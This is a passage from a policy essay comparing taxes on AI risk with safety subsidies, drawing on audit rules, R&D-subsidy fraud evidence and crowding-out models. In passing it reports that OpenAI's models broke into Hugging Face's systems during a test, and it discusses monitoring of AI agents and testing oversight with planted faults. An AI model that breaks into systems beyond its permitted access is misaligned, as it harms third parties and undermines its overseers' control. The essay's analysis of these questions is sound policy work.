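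A government could partly correct for capability by paying only for safety test scores above what equally capable models usually get. If those models usually score 70 and a developer's model scores 80, the subsidy would reward the extra 10 points. The developer would no longer gain just by training a larger model, but it could still train the model to pass that particular test.

Tests of what a system knows may also reveal little about how it behaves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system's answers to questions are a poor guide to how safely it acts as an agent. Similarly, in the 2024 results, more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests behaviour. A subsidy for safer agents should therefore depend on tests in which the agents carry out tasks.

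### What the Illinois audits would verify

Illinois will require audits that could provide some of the evidence for a subsidy. From 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

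The audit covers compliance with the act's main safety section, which requires the developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor could verify that the developer ran the promised assessments, considered the results before releasing a model, and gave senior staff enough authority. If the plan required a person to review every serious alert within a day, the auditor could check the records and count the exceptions.

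But the developer writes the plan, and the act sets no minimum for reviewers or oversight compute. Suppose one developer promises to review every alert and reviews 95 percent, while another promises "appropriate" review and checks 20 percent. The auditor might criticize the first developer and pass the second. A subsidy that relied on such audits would reward developers for making vague promises.

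The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), tells companies that AI audits differ from familiar ones because they involve judgments about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. However, the Illinois act requires the auditor to report on compliance and assess the developer's internal controls, but not to test the safeguards. The developer must explain in its plan how it uses outside experts to assess the safeguards, so an auditor could confirm that others had tested them without repeating the tests.

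The act also lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them from copying documents or taking notes. These rules protect trade secrets but would make it hard to analyse months of compute logs. The plan deals only with catastrophic risk, so the audit would not cover most of the fairness or privacy research that could earn the proposed 25 percent credit.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. A subsidy would need auditors who can examine both a company's accounts and its AI systems, and they are even rarer.

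### What the White House accord adds

Six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor or evaluator has to assess whether the controls are working. That assessment is closer to the information needed to award a subsidy than a check on whether a developer followed its own plan.

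However, the accord doesn't say who may do the assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't set qualifications for assessors, define independence or restrict conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree with an auditor to leave out the greatest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is still a good one, because two developers could both meet the commitment after audits of very different quality.

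Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that each will hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits. Until the standards exist, nobody can tell whether they will include anything a government could pay for, such as a minimum share of agents' actions that monitors must check.

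Accountants and technical testers are beginning to work together on similar problems. Desai describes a joint service from the accounting body AICPA and a certification company, AIUC, that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents. A subsidy audit could use the same approach, checking spending against payroll and compute records and testing oversight with planted faults.

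Subsidies would also put more pressure on auditors. If a developer claimed a 25 percent credit on $40 million of safety work, $10 million would depend on the auditor's report. The Illinois rule against paying for a favorable result would help, but the developer could still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency and replace a strict one. A government could avoid this by assigning auditors itself and running its own planted-fault tests on a random sample of claims.

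## Who would capture a safety subsidy?

A developer captures a safety subsidy when it receives public money without making its systems safer. It can relabel ordinary work as safety work, persuade the government to write generous rules, or claim from a scheme that smaller rivals can't afford to use. Estimates of relabelling, error and misuse in other research subsidies range from about 4 percent of the money to more than half, and the share has fallen when governments checked more closely. Companies can also capture a tax by lobbying for exemptions and lower rates.

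| Form of capture | How it works | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | A company reports ordinary engineering as safety research | Reported safety spending rises while a neighbouring budget falls |
| Shaping the rules | Companies argue for definitions that fit work they already do | Claims jump after a rule change, but the work stays the same |
| Entrenchment | Large companies can meet the conditions more cheaply than small ones | Large companies' share of the money exceeds their share of the research |

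### Real and relabelled research in China

The best evidence on relabelling comes from InnoCom, a Chinese program that cuts profit tax for companies that spend enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, qualifying firms paid 15 percent instead of 25 percent. Large firms had to spend at least 3 percent of their sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4 percent and small firms 6 percent. A large firm with sales of $100 million and profits of $10 million could therefore save $1 million in tax by raising its reported R&D from $2.9 million to $3 million.

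*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had a separate tax break before 2008 and began to cluster only after they lost it.

To find out how much of the extra R&D was real, the researchers looked at firms' other costs. Chinese accounting rules treat R&D as a type of administrative expense, so a firm could relabel office salaries or travel as research. At the threshold, large firms' other administrative expenses dropped by 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Some firms may really have moved money from administration to research, but the estimates barely changed when the researchers assumed this explained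 a quarter of the drop.

Chen and colleagues use a model of firms' choices to estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating firms reported. Firms with poor research opportunities relabelled more. Real research also increased, by 16.4 percent for the median participant. Together, these figures roughly imply that for every 100 a typical firm reported in R&D spending, 24 was relabelled, 65 was research it would have done anyway and 11 was new research. Its reported R&D rose by about half, but less than a third of that increase was real research.

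The same amount of relabelling would do serious harm in the earlier worked example, where the government pays the developer for oversight of each unit it builds. If the developer could pad its claims at no cost, each unit would become more profitable, and scale would rise from 11 to 11.6. Welfare would fall from 33 to 27.5, or to about 9 if each dollar of public money costs society an extra 30 cents, compared with 20 if the government did nothing. Relabelling does less harm when the subsidy covers research with a fixed cost, because the extra money goes to shareholders without rewarding the developer for building more.

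### How much difference checking makes

China's direct research grants had a worse record than InnoCom. *The Misuse of China's R&D Subsidies* (Boeing and Peters, 2024) compares the grants that listed companies received with what they spent on R&D between 2001 and 2011. It estimates that 42 percent of recipients used grants for something other than research, and that 53 percent of the money was spent this way. Consultants who helped such firms apply kept 20 to 50 percent of the subsidy.

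Misuse fell from 81 percent in 2001 to 18 percent in 2011. Most of the decline came after 2006, when the government introduced three-year bans, public notices and criminal referrals. Other reforms began at the same time, so the penalties may not have caused all of that decline.

HMRC (2023), the UK tax authority, audited a random sample of 500 R&D tax claims from small and medium-sized businesses. It estimated that error and fraud made up 24.4 percent of spending in its scheme for smaller firms, compared with its previous estimate of 5.5 percent. About half of all claims contained some error, but fewer than 10 percent showed signs of fraud. By 2023–24, after HMRC had hired more inspectors and demanded more information, error and fraud had fallen to 11.1 percent of spending in that scheme, according to the tax adviser ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

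An AI safety credit would have only a few large claimants, so a tax office could audit all of them. HMRC estimated error and fraud at 3.6 percent in the UK scheme that large companies use, but it left large companies out of its random audits and estimated their errors partly from past compliance work. Its earlier estimate for small firms, made without random audits, was less than a quarter of its later estimate, which used them.

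AI safety claims would also be harder to audit than most research claims. ABGI UK points out that a tax office can remove plainly ineligible claims more easily than it can settle claims that depend on technical judgment. Many AI safety claims would require such judgment, since the same work often improves both safety and capability.

### Would AI developers bother?

The law professor Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that AI developers mostly wouldn't divert a safety subsidy to capabilities work. In Arbel's view, they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy.

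This is a good argument against expecting large-scale fraud, but developers could relabel work without an elaborate scheme. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research, and 2 percent of it could reasonably count as either safety or product development. With a 25 percent credit, calling that work safety would earn the developer $10 million without changing the work itself. Chen and colleagues likewise find that firms can overstate R&D slightly at little cost, but that the cost rises quickly as the overstatement grows.

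A more generous subsidy would also encourage more relabelling. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, lowering the tax rate for qualifying firms from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points. A government that raised its safety credit would therefore need to spend more on audits.

### Rare diseases made to order

Arbel models an AI safety credit on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials on drugs for rare diseases. The rate is now 25 percent, according to the health advocacy group Families USA (2025). At first a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress extended the credit to drugs for any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients.

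The new rule was much easier to apply, but it let companies qualify by seeking approval for a small group of patients with a common disease. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, gives the example of a drug for late-stage Parkinson's disease, which is rare enough to qualify even though Parkinson's as a whole is not. Doctors can prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, so a narrow approval doesn't limit a company to a narrow market.

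Yin finds that the act raised the annual number of new trials for long-recognized rare diseases by an average of 68 percent. The effect was strongest in the first three years, probably because companies revived drugs they had shelved as unprofitable. But 40 percent of the 1,228 drugs that had qualified by June 2003 were for "new" rare diseases, mostly subsets of familiar diseases.

Some of these divisions made medical sense, because patients with the same disease can need different drugs. To identify the artificial ones, Yin looked at where companies had the most to gain. Companies seldom subdivided diseases that were already rare. Among diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients, trials for qualifying subgroups rose by 462 percent relative to more common diseases. Yin also tracked six diseases whose patient numbers rose above the limit. Trials for the whole disease fell by about 30 percent,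 while trials for qualifying subgroups almost quadrupled.

Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the act generated were for artificially narrowed diseases. At least 10 percent were simply relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway for the broader disease. The rest of the artificially narrowed trials might still have produced useful drugs, so a quarter is probably too high an estimate of the waste.

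Narrow approvals remained controversial. KFF Health News' *The Orphan Drug Machine* reports that the cancer drug Gleevec has nine orphan approvals, and quotes a doctor who calls the practice "salami slicing". Global Genes, a rare-disease organisation, describes a study of drugs first approved for rare diseases, which found that 40 percent of spending on them was for other uses. The researchers could not tell whether companies had planned those uses from the start. Besides the tax credit, another possible motive is the seven years of protection from generic competition that orphan approval brings.

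An AI developer could similarly describe a general tool by its narrowest safety use, for example by presenting the earlier bug-finding model purely as a monitor for AI agents. Love notes that the orphan credit covers trials for a qualifying use even if the drug has other uses. For AI, a sensible version of this rule would cover testing the tool as a monitor but not building it. Even that rule would be harder to police than the drug credit, because a tax office can check how many patients have a disease, and there is no equivalent number for safety research.

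### Who would write the definitions?

A few frontier developers employ many of the people who know which safety research is useful. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service could consult other agencies about eligibility, but all of these agencies would probably need the developers' advice. A developer could argue honestly, and sometimes correctly, that its own work should be eligible.

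*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, by Arbel and Mirit Eyal, recommends starting with broad categories of safety spending and refining them as the field matures. That would get money to researchers sooner. But companies already receiving money under a broad category would have a reason to object when the government wanted to narrow it.

Definitions also need updating when costs change. *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (1% Steps for Health Care Reform, 2021) argues that because drug development has become cheaper, the act now rewards some drugs that companies would probably have made without it. AI costs change much faster. A test that is too expensive for most developers one year may be routine the next, and the subsidy would then pay for ordinary practice.

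To detect this kind of capture, the government could publish companies' comments on draft rules and compare them with the final text. It could also check whether the amount of safety work rises along with subsidy claims. A looser rule doesn't prove that companies captured the process, though. Congress had a good reason to loosen the orphan drug rules in 1984, because the original test had put off nearly everyone.

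### Large developers and their smaller rivals

Suppose it costs any AI developer $500,000 in accounting and audit fees to claim a 25 percent tax credit. A large developer with $40 million of qualifying research would keep $9.5 million of its $10 million credit. A start-up with $3 million of qualifying research would keep $250,000 of its $750,000 credit, and if it had no profits to tax, a nonrefundable credit would be worth nothing that year.

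InnoCom had a similar gap in 2011, when about 80 percent of the small firms within reach of the threshold did not respond to the program, compared with 50 percent of large ones. Fixed costs may be one reason, but small firms also faced a higher R&D threshold and were more likely to fail before the tax savings made qualifying worthwhile.

The conditions of a safety credit could also favor large developers. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have the kind of public risk framework that the proposed 25 percent credit requires. They could meet the condition with little extra work, while a new developer would have to write a framework from scratch. Requiring one may be worthwhile for safety reasons, but the government could reduce the burden by providing a template and accepting a shorter document from companies with less capable systems.

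A subsidy that favors large developers is not necessarily bad for safety. They have the most capable models, so some of the most useful research can happen only at those companies. A model described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* also suggests that more competition can increase the danger. But entrenching large developers would raise their profits and leave the public with fewer independent experts to check the companies' work.

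### Rules that make capture harder

Refundable credits, which the government pays in cash to companies that owe no tax, would help start-ups, but they also attract companies that exist mainly to claim them. The UK responded by limiting cash payments under its small-firm scheme to £20,000 plus three times a company's bill for payroll taxes and social insurance. The same limit would suit AI safety poorly, because a small team can spend a lot on compute. The government could instead base the limit on verified spending on both staff and compute.

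Letting start-ups sell their credits is another option, but buyers would want a discount. If a $1 million credit sold for $900,000, a tenth of the subsidy would go to a company that did no safety work.

A cap on each company's total credit would limit how much the largest developers could take, but it would also remove their incentive to spend more on safety. With a $10 million cap on a 25 percent credit, a developer that already spent more than $40 million would receive the same payment however much it added. A better rule would pay only for spending above a company's multi-year average and cap that payment.

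The government could instead pay universities, non-profit testers or its own researchers. Developers could not then claim the subsidy by relabelling their existing spending, but they would still control access to their models. Funding for independent research would therefore need to come with a right of access. A panel of experts with no financial ties to the applicants would be a safer choice than individual officials to award the grants. In China, individual officials usually chose the recipients, and investigators looked into fifty officials at one provincial science bureau for taking bribes.

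Requiring developers to publish the research they claim a subsidy for would discourage some of them from relabelling capabilities work as safety research. A company would not want to reveal a technique that made its next model more capable, so it would be less likely to claim the subsidy for that work. Publication would also let smaller companies use the results. Some real safety research needs an exemption for sensitive findings, but developers could use the exemption to hide relabelled work. An independent reviewer, not the developer, should therefore decide what to withhold.

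Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. This would discourage companies from collecting the credit while neglecting safety, but would also give them another reason to hide failures.

A sunset clause, which ends the credit unless Congress renews it, makes recipients argue for the subsidy again. It works best if the government has collected evidence in the meantime, such as the results of random audits. Otherwise the recipients, who have the strongest interest in renewal, will also have the most information. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a ten-year period, which is a long time in AI. A three-year review of the definitions would catch outdated categories sooner without threatening funding for long projects.

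### How companies would capture a tax

Companies would have even more reason to lobby against a large risk tax. With the $34 billion tax from the earlier example, a developer that got the rate cut by 1 percent would save $340 million, or 34 times the whole $10 million credit. The average American would lose only $1 of protection, so few people would campaign against the cut. A subsidy worth billions would attract similar lobbying, but for a higher rate.

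Narotzki warns that companies might lobby against penalties, push for weaker standards or exploit loopholes. Faivre and Cen also list political capture among the limits of AI taxes. These are predictions, since no government has yet taxed AI risk. A developer could ask for exemptions for national-security work, academic partnerships or compute used for safety. The exemption for safety compute would in effect be a subsidy, and the developer could exploit it by relabelling ordinary compute as safety compute.

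A developer just above a threshold for training compute could also lobby the government to raise it or to count compute differently. The Chinese evidence suggests that good records make thresholds harder to evade. InnoCom firms relabelled administrative expenses, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they manipulated their sales figures, which the tax authorities could check against other companies' invoices. A tax that relied on cloud providers' records would be harder to evade than one that relied on a developer's own account of its training runs.

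Large developers might also support a tax if it hurt their rivals more than it hurt them. A licence fee of $50 million would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but could keep a start-up out of the market. A tax in proportion to risk would give large developers less of an advantage, because the companies with the most dangerous systems would pay the most.

A weakened tax can still do a lot of good. If lobbying halved the tax on harm in the worked example, effort would fall from 2 to 1 and scale would rise from 7 to 8.25. Welfare would be 43.3, compared with 49 under the full tax and 20 with no policy. With five such developers, exempting one would reduce total welfare by about as much as halving the tax for all five. The loss would be larger if the exempt developer built the most dangerous systems.

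The greater risk for a tax is repeal, because the companies that pay it have a reason to keep fighting it instead of defending it as they might defend a subsidy. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, so a new majority could also repeal the tax. Giving the revenue to safety researchers would create some defenders of the tax, though the researchers would then have an interest in keeping revenue high.

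Subsidies do not always last either. Congress has halved the orphan drug credit, the UK cut the rate for its small-firm scheme in 2023, and Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or set conditions on incentives for data centres. A subsidy is still likely to have better-organized supporters than a tax.

How much this matters depends on the type of safety work. For research with a fixed cost, a halved tax gives welfare of 40.8 in the earlier example. A subsidy that reimburses the developer's reported costs gives about 32, after allowing for relabelling at the Chinese rate and the cost of public money. If the subsidy is certain to last and repealing the tax would return welfare to 20, the tax gives higher expected welfare only if its chance of lasting exceeds about 58 percent. For oversight of each unit, a subsidy inflated by relabelling is worse than doing nothing, so even a tax that may soon be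 repealed is the better choice.

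## Would public money replace what developers already spend on safety?

A safety subsidy helps only if it pays for work the developer would not otherwise have done. Frontier developers already pay for some monitoring and safety research, so a tax credit on all of it would probably replace much of what they already spend. Subsidies in other industries have added more research than this would suggest, but mostly at small firms that were short of cash, unlike the largest AI developers. A tax raises a similar worry, because a company that pays for the risk it creates may feel less obliged to reduce it.

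### Counting only the extra spending

Additionality is the extra safety spending that results from each dollar of public money. If a $1 million grant raises a developer's total safety spending by $1 million, additionality is 1, and the developer spends as much of its own money as before. If the total rises by only $400,000, the grant has crowded out $600,000 of private spending. Additionality can exceed 1 if public money leads a developer to spend more of its own money.

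Suppose a developer spends $40 million a year on safety, and a 25 percent tax credit would lead it to spend $44 million. A credit on the full $44 million would cost the government $11 million and produce $4 million of extra safety work. The developer's own contribution would fall from $40 million to $33 million. A credit only on spending above $40 million would cost the government $1 million. The developer would still save 25 cents on each extra dollar, so it would have the same reason to add the $4 million.

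| Baseline | Safety spending | Cost to the government | Extra spending per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all spending counts) | $44 million | $11 million | $0.36 |
| $36 million | $44 million | $2 million | $2 |
| $40 million | $44 million | $1 million | $4 |
| $50 million | $40 million | 0 | No extra spending |

The government has to guess the baseline, because nobody can observe what the developer would have spent without the credit. If the guess is too low, the government wastes some money, but if it is far too high, the credit is useless because the developer would have to add $10 million of work before earning anything.

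### How a developer could lower its baseline

Suppose the government announces that next year's spending will be the baseline for the following five years. The developer postpones $10 million of its usual $40 million of safety work, which lowers the baseline to $30 million but also means its systems get less checking that year. When it returns to spending $40 million, it collects $2.5 million a year, or $12.5 million in total, for work it used to fund itself.

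The government could prevent this by using spending from before the announcement as the baseline, but old figures soon go out of date in such a fast-growing industry. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a developer's safety spending quadrupled in a year along with the rest of its budget, it would rise from $40 million to $160 million. A credit on spending above the old baseline would then pay the developer $30 million, even though safety's share of the budget had not changed.

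A rolling average keeps the baseline up to date and smooths out the jumps described earlier, but it removes most of the incentive. With a three-year average, an extra dollar of safety spending earns 25 cents this year. It also raises the baseline by 33 cents in each of the next three years, which costs the developer about 8 cents a year, or 25 cents in all. The developer gains only by getting the money sooner, which is worth about 4 cents at an interest rate of 10 percent.

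The baseline could instead be the share of research compute that the developer uses for safety, which would adjust automatically for growth. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But a developer could still raise its safety share by counting more jobs as safety work.

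Dean and Larsen (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) propose that companies log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and with which model. They argue that basic logs and public disclosure would not be enough to verify a slowdown in AI development if companies tried hard to cheat. With stronger audits, they think the error could be as low as about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all logged compute, the error could be as large as the entire share of compute that a developer spends on safety.

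### What developers spend now

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety work between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the clearest recent figure, and it comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026.

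Anthropic considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both capability and safety and the compute that runs the company's safety filters, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute understates the effort that goes into it.

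If that week was typical, the safety research that Anthropic counted cost at most about $600 million in compute over the third quarter, or 6 percent of the total that You reports. The real figure was lower because some of the company's compute serves customers. A 25 percent credit on all of this research could therefore cost the government up to $150 million a quarter even if Anthropic did no additional safety research.

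OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work after its models broke into the systems of the code-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI has disclosed that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and the company will not bill customers for this, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

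OpenAI did all of this without a subsidy. If the monitored work used $1 billion of compute, the monitoring would add $200 million, and a 25 percent credit would pay $50 million for a system that OpenAI already runs. A baseline from before July would not prevent that payment, because all of this spending would count as new.

The two companies' percentages are not comparable. Anthropic's is a share of all research compute in one week, while OpenAI's is a surcharge on selected work, and neither includes salaries. The evidence for 2025 is even weaker. Safety made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's published research, but perhaps only because the company was publishing more about its products.

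### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

Estimates of what a developer already spends on safety should rest on measured spending rather than public promises. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, to be led by a new Superalignment team. It disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

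The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI has said it promised the compute for AI safety, not for that team in particular.

The promise was also vague about timing. Quartz reports that one person complained it could have meant either 20 percent or 5 percent of compute a year for four years.

Suppose a developer promised to spend 20 percent of its compute on safety but spent 2 percent. If a government gave credit only for spending above the promised 20 percent, the developer would have to increase its safety compute tenfold before further spending earned any credit. Companies would also have a reason not to make such promises. If the baseline were 2 percent, the public would pay the developer to keep a promise it had already made.

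### When a provider does more, its customers do less

Crowding out can also happen between companies. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, both the AI provider and the firms that build on its system can collect data to make it safer. The provider's data helps every firm, but each firm's own data is a better fit for its product. If the provider collects *n* examples, each firm then collects

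*k* = max(0, *K* − *n*^ρ)

Here *K* is the level of safety at which another example would cost the firm as much as it saved in accidents. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data transfers to the firms' products. When the provider supplies more data, each firm collects correspondingly less, because it is already closer to *K*. The combined level, *k* + *n*^ρ, never falls, but it doesn't rise as long as the firms still collect some data of their own.

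In a hypothetical example, *K* is 100 and ρ is one half, so 2,500 examples from the provider contribute 50. Accident costs halve each time the combined level doubles.

| Policy | Provider's contribution | Each firm's own data | Combined level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 25 percent subsidy to the provider | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 |
| 25 percent subsidy to the firms | 37.5 | 78 | 115.5 |

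Subsidizing the provider does not make anyone safer, but it may save money because one provider can replace work that many firms would otherwise repeat. Subsidizing the firms raises the combined safety level because cheaper data makes a higher target worthwhile. However, the provider cuts back because its work now saves the firms less, so they will pay less for it. For each firm, the government pays for 19.5 units of data and the combined level rises by 15.5.

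The results reverse if the provider does more than the firms want. Suppose it contributes 120 without a subsidy, so that the firms collect nothing. A 25 percent subsidy to the provider then raises the level to about 132. The same subsidy to the firms has no effect, because it raises their target only to 115.5, which is below the provider's 120. A government should therefore find out whether the firms still pay for their own safety work before it decides whom to subsidize.

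The model leaves out catastrophic risk. Customers have little reason to pay to reduce that risk, so firms aim for almost no safety of that kind, and a subsidy to the provider would displace little of their spending on it. But the subsidy could pay for some work that the provider may already be doing for other reasons. One round of training can also reduce both catastrophic and ordinary harm, so firms could cut back on ordinary safety while the risk of catastrophe fell.

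### What grants and tax relief have achieved elsewhere

The best evidence on additionality comes from studies of research and development in other industries. Additionality is hard to measure because companies that win grants are often better than those that do not, and might have grown anyway. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) addresses this problem by comparing energy start-ups that officials ranked just above the cutoff for a US Department of Energy grant with those ranked just below it. These firms should be similar apart from the grant.

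*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that an early-stage grant raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. The grants also increased patents and revenue, and they helped most when firms had trouble raising money. Howell thinks it unlikely that the grants worked only because investors took them as a sign of which firms were good.

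The second round of grants was larger but achieved much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that the second round had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in heavily cited patents. Almost 40 percent of the first-round winners did not apply for it, and the applicants tended to be the weaker firms. A valuable program can therefore become wasteful if it keeps paying firms after the strongest ones have found private money.

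Tax relief has also increased research. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared firms on either side of the new asset limit after the UK changed which companies qualified for its more generous relief for smaller firms. The relief raised both research spending and patents for up to seven years, and firms working on similar technologies also innovated more. The increase in patents is some evidence that companies did not merely relabel other work as research, since relabelling would not have produced more inventions.

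An earlier version, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016), estimated that research spending rose by about 2.6 percent for each 1 percent fall in its after-tax cost. Economists call this number the price elasticity. It also estimated that total business research in the UK from 2006 to 2011 would have been about 10 percent lower without the tax relief.

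An elasticity can be turned into a rough estimate of additionality. If a credit covers a share *s* of all spending and the elasticity is a constant ε, the extra spending per public dollar is

[1 − (1 − *s*)^ε] / *s*

For a 25 percent credit, this gives:

| Elasticity | Increase in safety spending | Extra spending per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6, the UK estimate | 111 percent | $2.11 |
| 1 | 33 percent | $1 |
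| 0.33, as in the $40 million example | 10 percent | $0.36 |
| 0 | None | 0 |

A credit on all spending crowds out private money whenever the elasticity is below 1. The UK estimate is far above 1, but the elasticity of safety spending at a frontier AI developer is unknown, and there are good reasons to expect it to be lower.

### Why the largest AI developers may respond less

In both the American and the British studies, the effects were strongest among firms that were short of money, which Anthropic is not. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If a company like this turns down a $10 million safety project, it probably considers the project a poor use of money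 or staff.

Developers may be shorter of chips than of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose compute is already committed, so any extra compute for safety has to come from customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time, as described earlier, but makes customers wait longer for better systems, while taking it from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. A subsidy would therefore have to be worth more to the developer than the sales or research the developer gave up. Some of the money may also go to higher pay for the few people who can do the work.

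The largest difference is that ordinary research can earn a profit, while preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits other people. A 25 percent credit changes a developer's decision only on projects whose value to the developer is between 75 and 100 percent of their cost. The developer would fund more valuable projects without the credit, and would still lose money on less valuable ones.

The tests in the first example cost $50 million and reduce the owners' expected loss by $10 million. With a 25 percent credit, the developer would still pay $37.5 million for a $10 million benefit, so it would not run them. The credit would have to cover more than 80 percent of the cost for the developer to run the tests. A small credit on all safety spending could therefore pay for a lot of work that developers already do without getting them to do the work the public needs most. A grant that covers nearly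 the full cost of a few neglected projects would lead to more new safety work, though the government would have to choose the projects.

Howell's results apply better to small, independent safety companies, such as a start-up that builds AI monitoring tools and cannot yet persuade investors to fund a prototype. Officials could rank the applicants, fund those above a cutoff and compare the results on either side of it. They would need a better measure of success than patents, such as how well each company's tool catches planted faults. This method would not work for frontier developers because there are too few to compare.

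### When a fine becomes a price

Policies can also crowd out motives. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini worked with ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began to fine parents who picked up their children late. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, lateness went up after the fine began and stayed high after the centres dropped it.

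The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine let them feel they were paying for the extra time. Parents may also have taken the small fine as a sign that lateness did little harm.

Later studies have examined how reliable this result is. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) used the same design but collected more detailed records. The original data were weekly averages for each centre, which cannot show whether many parents were occasionally late or a few were late all the time. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) re-examined the finding with survey experiments, which let researchers control details that vary between real day-care centres. However, survey answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than behaviour under a real one.

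None of these studies involved a large company, and it is not obvious that a company has anything like a parent's guilt to lose, though the people who run it might. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. This kind of motive has limits. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

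Suppose the developer in the first example has founders and staff who care about the public, and who value removing the risk at $60 million on top of the owners' $10 million. The developer then runs the $50 million of tests without a tax. Now suppose the government introduces a tax at 2 percent of the correct rate, so that running the tests saves about $20 million in tax. If the managers decide that paying the tax settles their obligation to the public, they stop counting the $60 million. The tests are then worth only about $30 million to them, and they cancel the work. At the full rate, the tests would save $990 million in tax, and the developer would run them however its managers felt.

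A tax can therefore backfire only if it removes a concern that motivated the developer more than the tax saved by being careful. This is a real risk with a token charge, and a drawback of starting with a rate near the low end of the credible estimates. A tax equal to the full harm is meant to work as a price, so a developer that pays it and goes ahead is responding as intended.

The persistence of lateness in Haifa is more troubling, because a future government could repeal the tax. A developer that had come to treat safety as a way to reduce its tax bill might then test less than it did voluntarily before the tax.

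## What happens when developers race, or lie beyond the tax's reach?

In a race, a developer that spends an extra month on testing can lose the market. Taxing each developer for the harm its own system could do weakens the pressure to rush, provided the tax covers every serious competitor. A subsidy for safety also lowers the risk, but in some models, developers respond to safer technology by going faster. If a tax doesn't cover some developers, it can push dangerous work towards them, which is the best argument for a subsidy when rivals are abroad.

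### Safety and performance from the same chips

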